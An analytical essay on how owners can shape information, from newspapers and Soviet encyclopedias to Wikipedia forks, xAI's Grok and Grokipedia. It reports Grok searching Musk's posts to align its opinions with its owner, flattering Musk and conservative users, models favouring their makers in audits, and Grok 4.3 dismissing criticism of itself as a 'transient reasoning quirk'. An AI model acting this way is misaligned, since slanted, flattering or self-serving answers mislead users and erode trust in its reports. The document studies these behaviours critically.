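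These percentages imply that reposts per view rose by about 40% for Musk and 60% for the others. In February 2023 people had seen more of Musk without responding more readily to each post. In July 2024 they responded more readily to everybody, as expected after an assassination attempt on a candidate, so public interest must explain a good part of the jump. Musk's views still grew faster than the others', which could be due to a change in the ranking or to curiosity about a famous man who had just entered the campaign. Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can be sure without access to X's systems, and the company did not answer questions about their findings. The audit *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X showed Musk's account more often than any other, but the cause is uncertain there too.

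X has published much of its ranking code, but this doesn't rule out owner influence over the rankings. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 release back from the user's screen and found 13 places where the running system depends on something X left out. All 30 ranking weights, for example, have a published value of zero, and X sets the real ones elsewhere. The company could therefore favour an account without changing the public code.

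### Rewriting the encyclopedia

Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's chief of secret police, fell from power in the summer of 1953. In early 1954 the publishers of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia sent subscribers a letter that didn't mention him but recommended that they remove pages 21 to 24 of Volume V, and a portrait, with "scissors or a razor blade" and paste in the new pages enclosed, as Time reported. The new pages contained a greatly enlarged entry on the Bering Sea. TheArticle's *The importance of being Bering* relates a second-hand recollection of a Hungarian professor who received the package and didn't understand its purpose until he read the pages he was supposed to destroy, which were full of praise for Beria.

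The publisher needed thousands of subscribers to complete the revision, and its letter drew their attention to the change. Leaving material out of a new edition was less conspicuous, because a reader with only that edition would see no sign of the removal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (1982) reported that an edition of the official Soviet encyclopedia prepared that year left out Stalin's mass purges entirely, although they had been officially denounced since 1956. The effects of party control also continued after the party stopped giving orders. In the Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991), an editor said he sometimes could not find historians capable of writing honest entries.

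Croatian Wikipedia shows that a reference work can be bent without an owner or a censor. Its administrators, volunteers with powers over other editors, included a nationalist group that gained control of the project. A 2021 report by the Wikimedia Foundation, quoted in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), called this "project capture" by "an organised and ideologically aligned group". The public page histories recorded the edits, but the people with the power to act on them were responsible for them. By 2020 other volunteers had got many of these administrators removed. The Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, written in closely related forms of the same language, did not appear to have been captured, which the 2023 study attributes partly to differences in how they governed themselves.

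Ruwiki began in June 2023 as a fork of Russian Wikipedia, a copy that its makers develop separately. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, had been director of Wikimedia Russia. Its editors changed the copied articles to conform to Russian law. Wikipedia's licence permits copying, so they could do this without persuading any of Wikipedia's volunteers.

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with their Russian Wikipedia originals. The researchers used each page's revision numbers to find the last version the two sites had in common, then extracted everything Ruwiki's editors had added or deleted since. More than 97% of the articles were exact copies. Editors had changed only 1.75%, but those articles accounted for 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. Among articles linked to both Russia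 and Ukraine, they had changed 77.5%.

About 44% of the changed articles the researchers classified involved territory, sanctions or the wording used for the invasion. "Donetsk Oblast", the Ukrainian region, became the "Donetsk People's Republic", and words such as "invasion" and "war" disappeared. Russian government websites replaced Ukrainian ones as sources. Many other changes were routine updates to labels and templates, so the 1.75% overstates the political rewriting. But the comparison left out any articles written specially for Ruwiki, and it covers only the site's first months.

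Ruwiki's editors also worked more during office hours, making 53% of their edits on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% at Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that many Ruwiki editors were paid, though the difference may instead be because Wikipedia's volunteers live in more time zones.

### Who had to cooperate, and how it came out

| Case | Whose cooperation it took | What outsiders could see | How it came to light |
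|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, 2024 | The top editor, who passed on the decision | Nothing, since the editorial never ran | A news report, then resignations |
| Washington Post opinion pages, 2025 | An opinion editor willing to carry out the policy | The owner's note | Bezos announced it |
| Murdoch's papers, 2003 | Editors in several countries | Matching editorials, but no instructions | Rivals' comments and a diary |
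| Musk's posts, February 2023 | Dozens of engineers | A flood of his posts and a jump in views | Users' complaints and a leak |
| Musk's posts, July 2024 (unproven) | Unknown, perhaps a few engineers | A jump in views | Researchers' statistics |
| Beria entry, 1954 | The publisher and its subscribers | The letter and the old pages | Subscribers and the foreign press |
| Croatian Wikipedia | A group of administrators | Public page histories | Other volunteers and an official report |
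| Ruwiki, 2023 | Its own editors | Revision numbers shared with Wikipedia | Researchers' comparison |

Bezos could announce his policy because opinion pages are expected to take positions. An encyclopedia's owner can't as easily announce a position on disputed facts without damaging its credibility as a reference work, and so has more reason to keep quiet. Employees supplied the details in the two cases that became public against the owner's wishes, at the Los Angeles Times and at Twitter in 2023. An encyclopedia's owner who had only one model to alter would involve fewer people who might leak.

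Researchers could expose Ruwiki's changes without a leak because the Wikipedia originals were still available and Ruwiki had kept their revision numbers. They had to choose the pages carefully, since almost every article in a random sample would have been a faithful copy. The same comparison can work for the many Grokipedia entries that Grok adapted from Wikipedia, but not for those it wrote from scratch, which have no earlier version.

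## By what routes can an owner shape what a model writes?

A newspaper owner influences coverage through editors, by giving them orders, choosing who they are, or leaving them to guess what the owner wants. The owner of a language model can intervene at seven points between the first training text and the page a reader opens. The times in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Route | What one person with authority can change | Speed | Precision | What outsiders may find |
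|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Which texts go in, come out or get rewritten | Months | Low | Very little, unless the company lists its sources |
| Post-training | The rules and examples for the people who rate answers | Weeks | Medium | The raters' instructions, if somebody leaks them |
| System prompt | The wording of the standing instructions | Minutes | Uneven | Published prompts, or a prompt the model recites |
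| Retrieval | Which pages the model may find or must ignore | Minutes | High for a named source | Citations, but not the pages left out |
| Choice of entries | Which entries the model writes again, and when | Hours to days | High | Differences between saved copies |
| Approval of edits | The reviewer's instructions, or whether reviews happen | Minutes | High | The edit log, a public record of proposals and decisions |
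| Home page | Which entries visitors see first | Minutes | High | Saved copies of the page |

Training suits an owner who wants to change a model's general outlook, but an owner who cares about one fact can do more through search results and individual entries.

### Training and the people who rate answers

Musk planned to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to retrain the model on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quoted Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her. She thought changing the data would be "fairly expensive", but that xAI might well try. Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts", by which he meant politically incorrect but true claims, and some of them sent Holocaust denial.

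Outsiders would struggle to tell whether any of this reached a training corpus. When xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in 2024, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison could learn only that the company had trained it on "a large amount of text data". By July 2025 xAI had still not published a document describing Grok 4's training data, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The route is also imprecise. A model's answer about immigration, for example, draws on an enormous amount of other people's writing, so an owner can't edit that one answer by adding a few documents.

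Post-training takes much less material. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that a second model learns to predict how human raters would rank answers, and the company then adjusts the first model to produce answers that would rank highly. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 33,000 questions were enough to train the second model. The preferences carry over to questions that no rater saw, so whoever writes the raters' rules influences far more answers than anyone could check.

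In February 2025, Business Insider obtained xAI's rules for its raters, whom it calls tutors. According to BusinessGhana's reprint, *Inside Grok's war on woke*, tutors were to reward answers that did not moralise or "follow popular narratives uncritically". Grok was not to impersonate Musk unless a user asked. An answer about the "border crisis" in the United States was to include public criticism of the government's efforts, and the answer to whether white people can suffer racism was to be "a hard yes".

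Every developer needs rules of this kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. Several of xAI's rules would be unobjectionable at any company. The border and racism examples go further because they specify in advance what a good answer to a political question contains, though they don't show who wanted those answers. Axios mentions another technique, distillation, in which a company trains a small model on a larger one's output and can add an ideological leaning in the process.

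### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025 users, whom xAI allowed to read Grok's system prompt, found a new line in it telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without asking anyone, Fortune (2025) reported. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users complained. The line targeted one accusation against two named men, and it worked on retrieval. Grok could still find articles that made the accusation but was to disregard them.

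The second change, the "white genocide" passage, was cruder. Someone added it to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to an xAI statement that Neowin reproduced. For several hours Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and had violated its "core values", IT-Online reported. The company did not name the person responsible. That person had bypassed an existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts. Grok then questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and xAI did not clarify whether the same change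 was the cause, according to The Decoder (2025).

No one at xAI called the July changes unauthorised. A prompt from two months earlier had already instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The lines added in July about media bias and "politically incorrect" claims went further, though they still required such claims to be well supported. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

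On 8 July, Grok's account on X began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI's engineers tested the prompt piece by piece and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. By xAI's account, Grok went along with whatever was already in the conversation, including hate speech. Two of the three lines have no political content, and it is hard to believe anyone at the company wanted this result.

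The published prompts did little to explain it. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people had never appeared in them. He had first blamed two other lines, about biased media and politically incorrect claims, because those were the ones he could read. He also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could be responsible, since a small change of wording doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If Bicking is right, the prompt triggered the behavior only because Grok's training had left it unusually susceptible.

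### The New York Times test

The New York Times tested how such changes affect Grok's answers across many subjects, using 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters put the questions to Grok through its programming interface, which let them apply xAI's old system prompts and recreate the chatbot's earlier behaviour. The analysis, published in September 2025, covered thousands of answers, according to Here & Now.

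By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData, a statistics website.

Some of Grok's answers changed abruptly. It first declined to judge which political side was more violent "without neutral statistics", then named the left seven weeks later. On 8 July it said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. By then, The Decoder reports, xAI had told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. On 15 July the company restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

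The overall count is weaker evidence of a general move to the right than it sounds. Suppose 22 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left. Tossing a coin for each of the 36 answers that moved would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The pattern by subject is more informative. Under the same instructions, answers on economic questions mostly moved one way and answers on social questions the other, so an engineer who writes "be politically incorrect" can't be sure which answers will change or in which direction.

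The business version's answers resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which suggests that the public chatbot's slant in mid-2025 came mainly from its prompt rather than its training. However, the reconstruction depends on the record of prompts, which was incomplete in July.

### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

Several users noticed Grok 4 searching for Musk's posts within two days of its release on 9 July 2025. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked the model which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Its reasoning log showed that, before answering "Israel", it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and commented that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

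Willison looked for an instruction to consult Musk's views and found none. Grok readily recited its system prompt, which called for sources representing all parties to a controversy, and neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when asked for an opinion, it looked for Musk's. Four days later xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was xAI's product, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

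Other details fit this account. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and compared both sides' arguments at length. Another user's Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". The Decoder reported that a question about the best type of mango prompted no search for Musk. But post-training could still have contributed. If raters had tended to reward answers that matched Musk's views, the model could have learned to search for his views, and this wouldn't appear in any prompt.

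Grok's guess at what its owner wanted appeared on the screen. The nearest equivalent at a newspaper is an editor who guesses what the proprietor wants, but editors rarely write their guesses down.

xAI made its corrections in stages. By 13 July the prompt contained a note that forming preferences from its developers' public statements was not the right policy for a "truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". Two days later the company added a line requiring "independent analysis" and ruling out "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another addition told Grok not to search the web for its own identity. A Grok 4 prompt printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also lets the model ignore a user's demand for a particular format or a partisan answer to a political question, which would cover Willison's request for one word.

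In November 2025 Grok called Musk the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk said users had manipulated it with prompts designed to make it misbehave, but The Daily Beast said many of the prompts were open-ended. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was the July problem in another form, but the July instructions evidently did not stop Grok from flattering its owner.

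### Routes that exist only in an encyclopedia

A change to Grok affects a Grokipedia entry only when Grok rewrites that entry, so a person or program has to choose which entries to redo. Choosing entries is the route that takes the least work for an owner with narrow interests. Ruwiki's editors, for example, altered only a small but widely read share of its articles.

Grokipedia appears to have been partly rewritten in March 2026. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of American politicians from February and November of that year and found that the rewrite had hardly changed their average political lean. The paper also looked for special treatment of Musk's political allies. In races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000, Grokipedia edited 22% of the Republican candidates' biographies during the campaign,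 compared with 26% in similar races without his money, and those biographies had no detectable extra slant. The groups contained only 27 and 31 people, or about six edited biographies against eight, so the comparison could easily miss modest favouritism.

An owner who controls the approval of edits can veto everyone else's corrections. Grok reviews Grokipedia's edits, so whoever writes its review instructions sets the policy for every entry. Stopping reviews has a similar effect and takes less effort, because nobody has to reject anything. No reader's suggestion could succeed during Grokipedia's months-long halt in reviews, which began around April 2026. An outage or lack of interest could also cause such a halt.

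A person who picks the featured entries on Grokipedia's home page can influence what readers see without changing any text, much as an engineer who sets the ranking weights on X can. A researcher who compared every entry with Wikipedia's would miss this influence, and would need daily copies of the home page to detect it.

### Later versions of Grok

Timoneda's 2026 audit tested Grok and systems from five other companies in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Other language models scored the chatbots' positions from 0 to 10 and recorded refusals separately, since a chatbot can treat people unequally by answering only some of them.

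Timoneda compared saved Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 with Grok 4.3 conversations from July. On abortion, where 0 is the most anti-abortion position, Grok 3 rarely took a side until the second time a user pressed. It then told people what they presumably wanted to hear, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 answered sooner and agreed only with conservatives. Its answers averaged 0.83 with strong conservatives, 3.58 with moderate conservatives, and between 3.9 and 4.7 with liberals. With refusals counted as a neutral 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an audit that reported only averages would have shown almost no change.

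Grok 4.3's answers on climate change also shifted towards the user's views. When the user had revealed no politics, it scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus. With strong sceptics its score fell to 6.78, while the scores of the OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral systems stayed above 9.8. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to users who had expressed sympathy for it.

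The comparison of versions rests on small numbers. Grok 3 took a position with strong conservatives only twice, and a single AI judge scored both sets of conversations. The comparison also doesn't show which route produced the change. Timoneda notes that the shift matches Musk's public statements but that outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended it. Models also learn to agree with users because human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. This could explain why Grok flatters conservatives, but not why it stopped flattering liberals.

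### Do other companies' models favour their makers?

If one model can side with its company without being told to, other developers' models might do so too. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested this with 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories, using 25 differently worded requests. Other models then graded how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance.

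A simple average would mislead, because some models are kinder about everything and some scandals are easier to excuse. The researchers therefore modelled each score as

score = average + model + story + judge + request ± θ/2

with a plus sign when the story concerns the model's own maker and a minus sign when it doesn't. The other terms absorb a model's general kindness and a story's general badness, so θ (theta) is the extra favour a company's models show it. A θ of 1 would mean total praise for the maker and total condemnation of everyone else.

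xAI's models had the largest value, 0.148, which is equivalent to roughly 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale. DeepSeek's scored 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. All four results are very unlikely to be chance. The values for Alibaba (0.004), Meta (−0.003) and Google (−0.011) were indistinguishable from zero. In one exchange, the researchers gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's opinions and asked how a user should respond. "No changes needed", it replied, calling the episode a "transient reasoning quirk". They chose that answer because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical.

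At each of the four companies, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. That may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

The bias also depends on the question. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability of collapse when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate was biased. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair basis for ranking the companies.

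An owner can sometimes shape what a model writes with one line telling it which model it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of AI products, companies and chief executives. OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's in 90% of its choices on its public website, but in 51% through the programmers' interface, where nothing told it which model it was. It favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 10% of the time when told it was a competitor's model. The effect on chief executives was weaker. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity, though by less when told it was ChatGPT.

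The study did not test Grok, but its result makes xAI's explanation of the Musk searches more plausible. An instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" barely reduced the effect, which suggests that adding a sentence to the prompt may not be an effective fix.

Finke and Casper list three possible causes of the bias: the company intended it, it was a side effect of something else (such as training on employees' writing), or the model developed it by itself. Their experiment can't distinguish between these. As possible evidence of intent, they cite the published constitution in which Anthropic asks Claude to avoid harming the company's reputation. That passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, not from news coverage, though a model might apply it more widely. The bias affects readers the same way whatever its cause, but an owner can truthfully deny having ordered it only if the company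 didn't intend it.

### Which restraints on newspaper owners remain?

Newspaper staff were a weak restraint, but an owner still needed some of them to agree, whereas one person can change a system prompt. If xAI's accounts are true, single employees altered Grok's politics in February and May 2025 without a colleague's consent. The review that the company then promised adds a second person who can stop a rogue employee, but an owner can overrule both. Post-training still involves many people, and somebody passed xAI's rules for tutors to a reporter.

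Publicity worked well in February, when users could read the offending line and xAI withdrew it, but less well in July, when the published prompts did not include the key line. By April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published its chat products' prompts.

Customers limit an owner's influence because they can leave. xAI presumably keeps its political instructions out of the business version of Grok because companies that build software on it don't want the opinions in its answers to change overnight. Willison told the Associated Press that he would need transparency before building on it. Readers of a free encyclopedia, however, have no subscription to cancel, and few would notice a changed entry. People who doubt Grok can also ask another company's model, which offers some protection as long as that model doesn't rely on Grokipedia.

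A model's training can work against its owner's wishes, an obstacle with no counterpart at a newspaper. Before the May 2025 incident, Grok had often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In the Times test, a third of the answers moved left while xAI was trying to make Grok less "woke". But a model can't refuse to be retrained, and when prompt changes seemed inadequate in July 2025, xAI next worked on the model itself.

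## Does Grokipedia's content reflect its owner's views?

Most measures researchers have tried place Grokipedia further right than Wikipedia on political subjects, and reviewers have found its entries on Musk and his companies more favorable to him than Wikipedia's. Neither finding shows that anyone at xAI asked for such a slant. Much of the apparent disagreement between the comparisons arises because they examine different entries and different features, such as sources, wording or tone.

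### Which entries Grok rewrote

The largest comparison, *What did Elon change?*, covers 883,858 entries, or 99.8% of the site in its first days. Harold Triedman, who wrote it with Alexios Mantzarlis, discloses that he works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the arm of the Wikimedia Foundation that sells data services to companies. He says he did this research independently of that work, and he and Mantzarlis published their data and code. Mantzarlis also co-wrote Indicator's article on Grokipedia, so the two analyses do not independently confirm each other.

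They found that 56% of the entries carried a notice saying the text was adapted from Wikipedia. To measure how similar the entries were to Wikipedia's, they split each article into short overlapping passages, converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists. Identical passages score 1 on this measure. Entries with the notice averaged 0.90, and those without it averaged 0.77.

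Grok rewrote disputed subjects much more often than others. Of 2,056 entries on subjects Wikipedia classes as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with about 44% of the whole site. Grok also tended to rewrite the articles that Wikipedia's editors rate most highly and to leave the poorly rated ones alone. Using a statistical model, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that an article was more likely to be rewritten if it had many references or if editors had recently been undoing each other's changes. This pattern would be expected whether the aim was to correct bias, as Musk says, or to introduce it.

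Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, looked for the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles on Grokipedia and found 17,790. The pairs fell into two distinct groups: 34% of the Grokipedia entries were close to Wikipedia's text, and 66% were heavily rewritten. The rewritten entries had a reading level suited to university graduates, while Wikipedia's versions suited students in the last years of school.

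### What the entries cite

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of about 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed, and they blacklist the worst. Among Grokipedia entries without the adaptation notice, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of the same articles on Wikipedia. Part of this gap is due to length, because entries with more citations are more likely to include a bad one. Blacklisted sites made up 0.1% of all citations on Grokipedia and 0.04% on Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles cited neither.

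Because the blacklist comes from the very editors Musk accuses of bias, Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the test with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. The lowest-rated sites made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's. This won't persuade readers who distrust professional raters as much as they distrust Wikipedia's editors, and most citations in both encyclopedias are to sites that neither the blacklist nor the scores cover.

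The research seems to conflict on how much Grokipedia cites. Triedman and Mantzarlis report nearly twice as many citations as Wikipedia, whereas Mohammadi and Yasseri report 20 per 1,000 words compared with Wikipedia's 35. Both can be right, because

citations = citations per word × number of words

The claim that Grokipedia has "twice as many sources" as Wikipedia is true of the site as a whole but false for many of its best-known subjects. Grokipedia cites sources at 20/35 of Wikipedia's rate, so an entry has to be 3.5 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart to contain twice as many citations. Many entries are that long, and across the whole site the typical entry without the notice has an outline 4.6 times as long as its counterpart's. But Wikipedia's most-edited articles are already long, and Grokipedia's versions are only about 22% longer, so they should contain fewer citations in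 total. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles collected in September 2026 and found an average of 258 citations per article in Grokipedia and 337 in Wikipedia.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues also sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. News reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. Grokipedia relied more on think tanks and campaigning organisations (2.7 times Wikipedia's share) and on posts by private individuals (4.9 times). Triedman and Mantzarlis had found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only 2 among Wikipedia's, but their count of websites misses the scholarly books that Wikipedia often cites through Google Books or the Internet Archive, or without any link.

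These categories don't show political leaning, since a think tank can lean either way. To measure that, Mohammadi and Yasseri scored each news site by the social media users who share its stories, then compared the average score for each pair of articles. The averages hardly differed for the near-copies. In the rewritten entries, the sources shifted right on average, although many entries shifted left, and the news sites Grokipedia cited most still leaned left overall. The strongest rightward shifts were in religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was among the most heavily rewritten subjects but not among those with the largest shifts, which is a little surprising if the purpose was to promote an owner's politics.

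### How the entries are worded

*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. It used a program trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles to score every sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles in both encyclopedias leaned left on average. Grokipedia's articles scored further right on all six subjects, clearly on four of them. They also tended to place right-leaning sentences nearer the top, where more people read them.

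Six pairs are too few to represent an encyclopedia, and the scoring is crude. One Grokipedia sentence gave the death toll of the Sandy Hook school shooting and mentioned the calls for federal action that followed, and the program classed it as left-leaning. That label may reflect the kind of newspaper that covers such topics rather than any opinion in the sentence.

Hadad and colleagues had a language model look for praise and controversy in the introductions to popular Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The two encyclopedias generally praised the same people, but Grokipedia's introductions to Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth contained more praise than Wikipedia's and less about controversy. These articles were exceptions, so they don't indicate how Grokipedia treats Republicans in general.

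Two larger studies of politicians give a better idea of that. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) started from people who had served in the governments of 177 countries, of whom 1,394 had usable articles in both encyclopedias. Each politician's ideology was taken from experts' ratings of their party. Four language models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated every article on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

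The judges called Grokipedia's articles biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 30%. Grokipedia portrayed a politician 0.22 points more favourably if their party was one standard deviation further right on economics, while Wikipedia showed no reliable difference. Politicians from parties that support LGBT equality did slightly worse in Grokipedia and slightly better in Wikipedia. Ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also favoured politicians from parties more committed to democratic norms, which Musk's critics would not predict.

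All four judges rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, the model that writes it. The difference was smallest in Grok's ratings, at 0.04 points, and largest in Claude's, at 0.24. The judges differed greatly in strictness, with DeepSeek rating 87% of all the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. Vlahos and colleagues did not check any of the ratings against human readers' judgments. They also modelled their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, but 86% of the ratings stayed the same when they removed the definition from the instructions for a sample of 100 pairs.

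Koch and Posztos used a program that estimates the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two. For example, Wikipedia simply reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia's sentence about the signing begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the program gives a probability close to 1 that its author supports conservatives. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Among Democrats the figure was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

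For 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, they compared the lean with a standard score of voting records, which runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). On average, Grokipedia's lean differed from Wikipedia's by

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

where a positive number is a move to the right. A conservative at +0.5 moves right by 0.18, and a liberal at −0.5 moves left by 0.05. Koch and Posztos emphasise the slope. Grokipedia exaggerates the distance between the parties, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of his or her supporters. It's hard to see why an owner who wanted to help Republicans would order flattering biographies of liberal Democrats. But the constant matters too. A politician exactly in the middle moves right by 0.067, and only those below about −0.3 move left at all. So there is a tilt to the right as well as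 a stretch.

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the program can't distinguish an author who takes a politician's side from one who describes the politician's positions at length. Vlahos and colleagues asked their judges directly about favouritism, so their result is the better evidence on that point, although it covers mostly different people and relies on AI judges.

### Is Wikipedia the right yardstick?

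Nearly all these results are relative to Wikipedia. If Wikipedia leans left, an encyclopedia to its right might be closer to the centre, which is roughly Musk's case for Grokipedia.

Some evidence supports the claim that Wikipedia leans left. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite early research that found a modest left-leaning slant, which weakened over time. Vlahos and colleagues cite a 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found a mild to moderate tendency in Wikipedia to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative language. Their own judges found that Wikipedia favoured politicians from parties with liberal positions on LGBT equality and immigration. Eibl and colleagues used a program that rated most of Wikipedia's articles on their six subjects as left of centre. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately young, white, Western and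 male, and its rules require articles to rely on what established publishers have printed, so any slant in those publishers is likely to carry over.

In *Grokipedia*, written before the launch, Yasseri (2025) accepted that Wikipedia is biased but argued that an AI alternative would be "the same at best". The main reason, given in his later paper with Mohammadi, is that people can see and argue about bias on Wikipedia, whereas in Grokipedia it is embedded in a model's behaviour. Koch and Posztos cite research that found less bias in articles that editors had revised more often, which is some evidence that the arguing helps.

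That reply concerns how an encyclopedia corrects itself, and it doesn't settle which text is fairer today. The audit by Vlahos and colleagues comes closest to settling that, because its judges rated each article separately instead of measuring its distance from Wikipedia. On that evidence, both encyclopedias are politically slanted, Grokipedia more so. The size of the effect matters to Musk's argument, because removing a slant as large as Wikipedia's would have brought the influence of ideology close to zero, but that influence is almost four times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. A reader who thinks the judges lean left, as many language models do, could reasonably discount these findings, though Grok's ratings, which also went against Grokipedia, are harder to dismiss on those grounds.

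### Entries in which Musk has a stake

Business Standard's *How different is Elon Musk's AI-powered 'Grokipedia' from Wikipedia?* found that Grokipedia's entry on Musk described his ventures "in glowing terms", unlike Wikipedia's. According to Nepal Page's *How Elon Musk’s Wikipedia-Alternative ‘Grokipedia’ Describes Elon Musk*, a reprint of a Time article, the entry at launch also left out Grok's "white genocide" episode and the gesture Musk made at an event for Trump's inauguration in January 2025, which many people compared to a Nazi salute.

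Wikipedia, which has an obvious interest in the matter, cites press reports that Grokipedia matched Musk's views in its entries on Tesla, his brain-implant company Neuralink, and Parag Agrawal, the Twitter chief executive he dismissed. The New York Sun's *Grokipedia Is Misunderstood*, which values the site as an AI tool, says even a fan of Musk would "raise an eyebrow" at the Tesla page.

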